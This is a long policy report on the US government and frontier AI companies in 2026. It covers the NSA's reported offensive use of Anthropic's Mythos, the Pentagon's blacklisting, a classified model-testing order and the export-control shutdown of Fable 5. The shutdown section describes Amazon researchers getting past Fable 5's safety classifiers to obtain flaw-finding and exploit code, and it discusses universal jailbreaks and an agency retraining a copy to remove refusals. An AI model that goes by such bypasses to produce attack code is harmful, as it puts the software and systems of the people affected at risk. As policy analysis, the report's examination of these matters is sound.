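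Looking for weaknesses in a Chinese network could mean studying copies of its software in a Maryland laboratory, or it could mean probing the network itself, which is an operation even if nobody steals anything. So there is fairly good evidence that the NSA was preparing to use Mythos for attacks, but little evidence about whether it had done so. All of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, both officials and others, and some of them wanted to protect the agency's access.

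### The dispute over usage limits

Claude was the first commercial language model that the US government allowed on classified networks. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the two sides renegotiated the terms early in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Pentagon officials told the Times that Anthropic started with 25 pages of restrictions and, after months of talks, was down to two restrictions, which ruled out domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February Amodei told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that Anthropic would not supply anything without assurances on both.

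Hegseth replied, correctly, that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles. But his comparison describes the relationship the Pentagon wanted more than the one it had, because Raytheon can't do much about a missile after delivering it, while an AI company keeps control of a model that it runs itself. A model's training may also make it refuse some requests wherever it runs.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits covers hacking into foreign governments' networks. Anthropic could therefore send engineers to the NSA without obviously breaking its rules, and the dispute isn't evidence that the company refused to help with offensive hacking. It is also unclear how much the limits mattered in the dispute. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI later added safety clauses to its Pentagon contract after a public backlash, and the department accepted them. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo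 on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* traces the dispute partly to Anthropic's questions about the reported use of Claude in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran.

By early March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that usually goes to companies that officials suspect of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. The department used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Because the rulings concern different laws, the government could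 lose the California case and still exclude Anthropic under the other designation. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case.

The appeals court split 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That argument would apply to any company that runs or updates a model for the military, including OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic differed from the others mainly in having refused the Pentagon.

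The Pentagon was slow to carry out the ban. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said on September 10 that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month earlier, officials had told the Times that the figure was close to 100%. In July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1, but within a month it told them they could wait.

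### The NSA loses Mythos 5

The NSA kept using Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban, until an export-control order from the Trump administration stopped it, at least for a while. The order forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 in June, and some NSA analysts then learned that they would lose the model. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

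The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, reportedly lost access to Mythos as well. A US official told The Economist's defense editor that the teams' authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for selected defenders. So a team at the NSA apparently depended on a private company's access terms to test classified American networks.

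The Commerce Department gave permission to reactivate Mythos 5 at the start of July, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The interruption was short, but it would matter a great deal to a team in the middle of an operation. The NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because another part of its own government acted against the company that made it, whereas no supplier could have cut the agency off from EternalBlue.

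### Cyber Command's plan to swap models

Cyber Command wants to avoid depending on any one company. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* that the command is building infrastructure that lets its operators change models without rebuilding everything around them. They could even choose "an open-source made-in-China model" if it suited the job. Novotny said he was "zero percent concerned about politics". In 2026 the command had dedicated funding for AI programs for the first time, and was using some of the money to try out commercial products.

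A Chinese model with downloadable weights has one advantage here over an American service, because neither the developer nor the US Commerce Department could switch it off remotely. But Cyber Command would have to be confident that the model had no hidden weaknesses, which is hard with any model and especially awkward with one from the country it might want to attack.

The command wants more from AI models than a chatbot for analysts. Novotny discussed how the command would keep hospitals and schools off the target list "if we train a model to go hack an entire country". He ruled out tools that act with no human involved, though the command was testing different amounts of oversight.

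In an internal email in May, General Rudd announced a joint task force of Cyber Command and the NSA. It is meant to speed up the deployment of models from OpenAI, Google and others on the most secret networks of the Pentagon and the NSA, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relied on reporting by Politico. Gizmodo quotes Politico as saying the task force will study how the Pentagon can safely use leading models "in all aspects of its missions", which would include attacks.

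ThreatBeat notes that Cyber Command also plans a Cyber Warfare Innovation Center, where its operators will work alongside people from industry. This sounds like a permanent version of what Anthropic's engineers were reportedly doing at the NSA. If it works, the command will get tools that fit its missions better, but it will also rely more on outsiders who know how those tools work.

Swapping models is harder in practice than in theory. The Pentagon needed more than half a year to move most of its classified work off Claude, even though it was in a hurry. Two models that accept the same instructions may still make different mistakes, so a team that has learned when to trust one has to learn again with the next. Some of Novotny's infrastructure is presumably meant to shorten that process, and the Pentagon's migration suggests why he wanted it.

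### Buying instead of seizing

CIA Director John Ratcliffe has said it would not be misplaced to compare AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons," but the agencies have mostly sought these models the way government departments get other software. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One (2026), and the agency was in extensive talks with leading developers. Kosiba was asking for degree 1 on this report's scale with every company, and for a role in the government's voluntary tests.

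One of the better reasons to buy models rather than seize them is that a customer can use several companies' models and switch as the lead changes. An agency that seized Mythos Preview in April would have owned an outdated model by June, when Mythos 5 was already in use. Michael made a similar point about the Pentagon's earlier reliance on Claude, saying that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week". An official told the Times that the Pentagon had once integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. To do this by seizure, the government would have to take over every leading company and hope that their researchers kept working as well as before.

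If the NSA needed Anthropic's engineers to get the most out of Mythos, a copy of the weights would be less useful to it without them. The government can order a company to hand over model weights more easily than it can order the company's staff to be helpful.

The sources don't show that anyone at the NSA weighed these options and chose to buy. The agency may have taken the quickest route, and a purchase in peacetime is weak evidence of what it would do in a war or after a vendor's refusal. The Anthropic dispute is slightly better evidence, because the vendor did refuse. The Pentagon punished the company and bought from its competitors, which it could do only because they had models that were nearly as good. But in hacking, where officials thought Mythos was ahead, the NSA kept using it despite the blacklisting.

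### Why an agency might still want its own copy

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, directs the military and intelligence agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their people depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense there was "absolutely no question" that this came from the Anthropic dispute.

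The memorandum gives orders to agencies, which have to get the terms into their contracts with vendors. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes this less precisely, as a ban on vendors disabling their models. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the policy won't stick unless the government adds the terms company by company.

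The memorandum also bars companies from having the "capability" to interfere, which is stricter than denying them the right. A contract can take away a company's right to switch off a model that runs in its own data center, but the company would still be able to do so. If agencies read the text literally, they will want the most important models on machines the vendor can't reach, which means having their own copies of the weights.

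Continuity isn't the only reason to want one:

- **Secrecy.** A copy on a closed network would hide the agency's targets from the company. Embedded engineers might still learn a good deal, and the Trenchant case showed that trusted insiders sometimes sell what they know.
- **Refusals.** The agency could retrain its copy to do work that the company has ruled out on principle.
- **Stability.** An operator who has tested a tool against a copy of the target wants exactly the same tool on the day of the attack. Vendors improve their services all the time, and an improvement can change how a model behaves in the one situation that matters.
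- **Capacity.** Some officials thought that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An agency with its own machines doesn't have to compete with banks for the company's.

A private copy needs a secure data center, and the US government doesn't have enough of them; the memorandum gave officials 90 days to plan more. A model on a government network may also lack the tools that make it useful. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform, couldn't run agents or connect to email. But GenAI.mil is an unclassified service for the whole department, so the NSA's hackers may well have something better.

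The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows waivers of up to a year for critical work. Breaking Defense points out that the NSA's use of Mythos fits this exception. The memorandum also lets agencies build their own AI when no commercial product is suitable. If the NSA trained its own model, it would have sole custody of it without taking anything from a company, but it would have to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for the researchers and chips needed to make a good one.

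None of these reasons requires the company to give up its own copy. An agency would need that only if it wanted to keep everyone else from using the model, and even then, limiting the list of users might achieve much of that. The White House tried this in the spring when it rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal. But by June, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic had expanded the program by more than that.

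## Executive Order 14409: the NSA decides which models are covered

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Until then the NSA had dealt with Anthropic mainly as a customer, and the White House had followed no published procedure when it objected to the company's choice of users. The order assigned the NSA Director to decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. It gave the Director no power to stop a release and disclaimed any intention to license models. Within weeks, though, the administration was deciding when companies could release their models.

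### From the May draft to the signed order

In early May, officials were still considering several schemes. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described one in which the Pentagon would test the safety of models that federal, state and local governments use. Another would have given the government a formal role in vetting all new models before they went on sale. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials preferred a weaker version, in which the government would see new models first but couldn't block them. The order as written follows this weaker version.

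The signed order also cut the time the government can have a model before release, from a reported maximum of 90 days in the draft to 30, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, approved of the cut because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. Mythos Preview, for example, had a successor within about two months.

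Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also supported early access for spy agencies. He said in May that it would be "insane" for them not to have it, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He wanted the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, to have a role too, but the order gave Commerce only a small one.

### What section 3 provides

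Section 3 of the order, formally titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up a testing system: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA Director, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Department and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

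Their first task was to create a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no other definition of the term, so a company can't work out for itself whether its model qualifies.

The order is ambiguous about what the NSA Director decides. Right after the words about determining the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the Director. Read literally, this means the Director sets the threshold, but most readers assume that the Director also decides which models are above it. Either way, the Director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Commerce has a say in designing the system, but the Director isn't required to consult it on the determination. The order doesn't name CAISI.

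The departments' second task was a voluntary framework under which developers could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access

The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company gives a model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did, the government could have access months before the public. But a model that is never released has no release date to count back from, so a company could keep it from the NSA and still comply with everything in section 3, much as OpenBrain keeps a model from the British institute in AI 2027.

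Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. That clause limits only section 3, however, and section 5 leaves the departments' other legal powers untouched. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so if officials began licensing models by other means, a company would need another legal basis to challenge them.

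### The clearinghouse

The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

Gold Eagle takes in reports of software flaws found with AI, checks whether they are real and removes duplicates. The reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. A coordination center at the institute can then tell the software's makers. The Treasury manages the program, and CISA and the Pentagon contribute, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. A White House official told reporters that the program would also look for flaws itself, using closed models such as Mythos.

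The Treasury is an odd choice to lead this work, although large banks were among the first users of Mythos. Experts told Geller that the department lacked the skills for it and was not trusted by the people who find and fix flaws. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, pointed out that Congress had already given CISA the job of sharing information about flaws, and that the administration had since cut the agency.

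Gold Eagle will also get reports of only a small share of flaws, because submitting them is voluntary and most researchers go directly to the software's maker. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that CISA doesn't intend Gold Eagle to replace existing disclosure programs. Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft strategist, told Geller that the coordination center had too few analysts, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months. The program could still help with patches, because the government knows which systems foreign spies and criminal gangs are attacking and can tell a hospital or a power company which repair to make first.

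Moussouris called the store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", who could get from one break-in what they would otherwise have to collect from more than a thousand projects and companies. The NSA's part in the program also raises the concern that the reports could be used for espionage. Neither the order nor the launch announcement from the White House (2026) prohibits this, and neither mentions the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

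There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the reports this way. Flaws that outsiders report would be of limited use to the agency, because the makers usually hear about them soon. Flaws that the government finds with its own copy of a model, or its own account, would be more useful because nobody outside the government needs to know about them.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company called Larkspur has trained a model called Finch. It plans to give Finch to selected partners on March 31 and to the public on May 15. If Larkspur takes part in every step that the order describes, the process might go like this:

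1. In January, Larkspur's own tests show that Finch can take over a practice network. The company asks the government whether Finch is covered, though nothing in the order forces it to ask.
2. In February, government testers run Finch through the classified benchmark. The order doesn't specify whose staff do this, but the NSA's are the likeliest. The NSA Director consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, then declares Finch covered. Larkspur hears the result. Its staff may not learn what the tests were or how close Finch came to the threshold.
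3. On March 1, Larkspur gives the government access. This could be an account on the company's own service or a copy on a government network.
4. During March, Larkspur and government officials choose the partners, perhaps a bank, a maker of hospital equipment and a power company. CISA has a separate duty to help places like rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models where appropriate.
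5. On March 31, the partners start looking for flaws in their software. They can report what they find to Gold Eagle, which the Treasury manages, and the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon can pass the reports on to the software's makers.
6. On May 15, Larkspur releases Finch to the public. The order doesn't require anyone's approval.

Steps 2 and 3 are degree 2 on the scale of control because the NSA tests the model before release. Step 4 is partly degree 4 because officials help choose the users. CAISI is not on the list, though it could test Finch under its own agreement with the company.

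Suppose that during March the NSA finds that Finch can break into a network that controls weapons. The order has no procedure for this. Officials could ask Larkspur to wait, and Larkspur could refuse. To stop the release, they would need a power from another law, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after the signing.

### The system in practice

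About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the order took effect. Gizmodo's summary of the report names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. The pause seems to have lasted, since CAISI was still not publishing research in November.

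The departments finished the framework by their August 1 deadline, but the White House wouldn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the benchmark and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. Hiding the benchmark makes obvious sense, because a published list of the government's hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to do well or badly on them. It's harder to see why the framework needs to be secret. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was supposed to contain rules on matters like confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and only companies in the program would see it.

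The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those companies. A smaller developer outside the program wouldn't know what joining involved. Allied governments also didn't know whether they could count as trusted partners.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November, Cairncross's office still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

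The NSA spoke about its part of the work only in general terms. In August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all the models, but he didn't say whether any company had given it an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* adds that his remarks didn't establish that the testing program was fully running. The White House had also told developers that the program wouldn't cover open-weight models, so it could give the NSA only some of the access it wanted.

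On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton's office oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei inferred that the NSA's hidden role in AI safety "almost certainly" contributed to the choice, but the announcement supports this only weakly. The task force is supposed to coordinate federal AI policy and talk to consumers, religious organizations and companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other members include the Federal Trade Commission chairman and the head of the government's personnel office, who have no obvious part in testing a model's hacking ability. Still, an intelligence official now leads the administration's general work on AI and reports on it to the president and the White House chief of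 staff.

VandeHei's article of December 6 is the most important report on the system's use, and the hardest to check. The "several models" that it says the administration rejected or pulled back could include three that were already publicly known: two that the government forced Anthropic to withdraw in June, and one whose release it asked OpenAI to limit. Those three might be enough for "several", but VandeHei described regulation that officials keep "under wraps", which suggests there were other cases.

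VandeHei also said that the NSA "occasionally slows" models, while the administration rejects them. If the distinction is deliberate, the NSA tests the models and raises objections, and someone else in the government makes the final decision.

### Whether this is licensing

Critics called the system a form of licensing almost as soon as Trump signed the order. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* described the system as effectively mandatory and predicted that every leading company would take part. On June 16, the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested that the government's action against Anthropic's Fable 5 might preview how the order would work.

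Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He claims that the government's actions together amount to a license, not that any single one created it. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

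OpenAI waited 12 days for that approval, a short delay for regulation. Conner argues that the company could hardly treat the request as optional, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to agree, such as wanting good relations with a large customer.

The timing weakens this argument. The action against Anthropic and the delay of GPT-5.6 both happened before the framework was finished, so they can't show how it works, though they do show how the administration behaved without a procedure. VandeHei's report suggests that the administration kept rejecting models afterward, but it gives no dates, so some or all of those rejections could also have come before August.

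The clause against licensing doesn't refute Conner either. It prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a license, and they appear not to have done so. They used export controls in one case and a request in the other. Officials can therefore comply with the text of the order while a company still needs the government's consent to release its best model. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have been in that position in the early summer of 2026. Whether they still are depends on the secret framework and on what happened to the models in VandeHei's report.

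An ordinary license would in some ways be better for the companies. An applicant normally knows the standard, gets a decision with reasons, and can appeal to a court, while a company that gets a phone call from the White House may have none of these protections. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened, but without published rules for choosing partners, outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

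Conner accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. His October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), returns to questions the secrecy leaves unanswered, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

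If this is licensing, the NSA isn't clearly the licensing authority. The Commerce Department issued the export controls, and OpenAI named only "the U.S. government" as the source of the request it received. The evidence that the administration has reached degree 4 is fairly good. The only evidence that the NSA itself has, beyond its share in choosing partners, is VandeHei's statement that the agency sometimes slows models.

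### The NSA or a civilian tester

The main argument for having the NSA test models is its skill, as VandeHei pointed out. The NSA can compare a model with the agency's own hackers and with exploits that nobody outside the agency has seen. It also knows things about foreign hackers that a civilian tester doesn't. A model that finds a flaw Chinese spies are already using is less of a new danger than one that finds a flaw nobody else has found, and CAISI might not be able to tell the two apart. The NSA makes a similar case for itself on its AI security center's page, where it advertises a "hacker mindset" and extensive knowledge of threats. The agency is not a neutral judge of its own skill, but few people dispute that its hackers are good.

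Secret tests also have a technical advantage, because developers can't train a model on problems they have never seen. If they train it on public test problems, deliberately or by accident, its score overstates what it can do. But outsiders can't notice if secret tests measure the wrong thing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly that the NSA Director both sets the standard and judges models by it. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, assess the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI companies. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

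The proposal would deal well with the secrecy around partners, since criteria for choosing a bank or a water company needn't reveal anything about hacking tests. It would do less to make the testing independent. The centers work under contract to the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, so they might be reluctant to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. One of the suggested centers, the Software Engineering Institute, already handles Gold Eagle's reports.

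Unlike the NSA, a civilian body would have no use for unpatched flaws, and bringing in outside assessors would not remove the NSA's interest in them. The NSA can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners get it. At the rate Mythos found bugs in SharePoint, a team that used those days to search software popular with foreign governments could build a useful stock of exploits before defenders had started searching. The order provides for "use" requirements on the government's access. These might forbid building such a stock, but they would be in the unpublished framework.

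It isn't clear how this would affect which models the NSA covers. A low threshold would give the agency early access to more models. It would also give selected defenders more models before the public release, and they would fix flaws that the agency might want left unfixed. An NSA Director who cared only about spying would therefore have reasons to set the threshold low and reasons to set it high, so bias in the threshold is hard to predict. It is even harder to detect because the threshold is classified.

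CAISI couldn't simply take over, because it would need far more money and many more cleared staff to match the NSA's testers. A more practical arrangement would keep the classified tests at the NSA and let CAISI test models separately and publish what it safely can. Before June, the administration had most of this in place. CAISI had agreements with the leading companies and was publishing its reviews. It still hears from those companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told both CAISI and the NSA about their progress on code-breaking, according to VandeHei.

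## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Executive Order 14409 gave officials no power to stop a company from releasing a model. On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department claimed that power under export-control rules. It told Anthropic that foreign nationals could not use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a license. By that night Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government had taken them off the market because of their hacking ability, without asking for their weights.

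### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to selected defenders in Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

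Anthropic had told officials the launch date several times and nobody objected, a source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved Fable, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*).

Officials were already unhappy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them abroad, which the administration approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these, according to the Washington Post, was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Officials told Axios that the administration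 then threatened export controls (*They screwed us*, 2026), but a source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the customer without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking ability of all the leading models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion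 in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the models withdrawn.

At 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which they didn't describe. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and worked on other companies' models. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

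### How an export rule can switch off a model

US export rules also apply when an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The law calls this a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a company lets a Canadian engineer in San Francisco read controlled source code, for example, the law treats this as exporting the code to Canada. The rule covers people on temporary work visas but not permanent residents.

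Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a license to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The department counted using a model over the internet as an export, although the user never receives the weights.

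Americans could still have used the models under these terms, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell who was American. It said it had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Checking passports at sign-up wouldn't have solved the problem, because many businesses build a model into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that such software may send requests automatically, including for foreign employees and contractors. If Anthropic gave a foreign national access by mistake, it risked the criminal and civil penalties Lutnick had warned of.

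The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that restricting foreign employees' access could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

The same order can have very different effects depending on how a company sells its model. Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers and became available again before Fable 5, even though it was the more dangerous model. A company that verified every user would be harder to shut down in this way, but it would also have built the system officials would need in order to approve users one by one.

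### Why the order came from Commerce

The Commerce Department administers the export rules and can use them quickly. The NSA has no power to issue an export-control order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that nobody had conducted an interagency review and that the law didn't require one. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications but don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, therefore had no formal say in the order.

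Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, even though the agency had wanted export controls, if the Post was right. The order didn't bar American citizens from using the model, so NSA analysts presumably lost access because Anthropic had switched it off for everyone. The NSA may have expected something narrower.

Kessler denied that the order came from Jassy's warning. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments. His account is hard to reconcile with the dates, because Commerce agencies had reportedly approved Fable a few days before the launch, and Lutnick sent his letter the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Officials may have changed their minds when they saw Amazon's report, which would be a good reason, but the department hasn't published an evaluation that would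 show this.

### Was Fable unusually dangerous?

Anthropic's main objection was that rival models could do the same things. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described the flaws in the demonstration the company had seen as minor and previously known. In tests Anthropic ran over the next two weeks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Amazon reported Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the report's one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a large financial stake in this result, but Amazon and the government both have the report and can easily check the claim.

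Security experts made a similar case in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director on June 14. Alex Stamos of Corridor organized the letter, which had more than 40 signatures that evening and soon had more than 100, from people at companies such as Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Google. The signatories argued that the bypass had only let Amazon use Fable to review code for mistakes, which defenders do every day, and that Chinese models were just months behind. Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft strategist, signed the letter. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report, and she told Axios that the government's reaction was "way out of line" with it.

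In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Stamos also said Fable could produce a "proof of concept", which shows that a flaw is real and can serve as a blueprint for an attack. Only the Mythos models, he said, could turn one into a complete automated attack. He added that a user couldn't give Fable the whole core of the Linux operating system and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon didn't claim otherwise.

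In their letter, the experts called the Mythos models "not uniquely good" at hacking but also complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". These claims are in tension, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little when these two disappear. The signatories could answer that Fable was the best model overall but that Amazon's bypass hadn't exposed anything special. That answer is consistent, and Anthropic's tests support it, but a better bypass might still have exposed something special, which is roughly what officials said they feared.

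The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, a White House adviser, and from unnamed officials. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a threat because none surpassed Mythos's level. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could make sure its own security was ready.

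This is a more serious argument than the one about the bypass. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. Anthropic also expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior. But one narrow bypass is weak evidence that a universal jailbreak is close, and testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one before the launch without finding it.

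The argument about safeguards also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to approved organizations. That part of the order makes more sense as a response to the dispute over Anthropic's foreign customers.

Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its fight with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by writing that "every passing day" proved he had been right to throw the company out. Other officials said the two disputes were unrelated. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research center at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that export control was a poor tool because it took the models away from allies just when they were supposed to be using them for defense.

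### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. Ten days later, Lutnick let a list of organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

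Anthropic made only a small technical change. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the new classifier can't have turned a dangerous model into a safe one.

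Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that are a real advance in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff on hand during the tests.
- It will tell them promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
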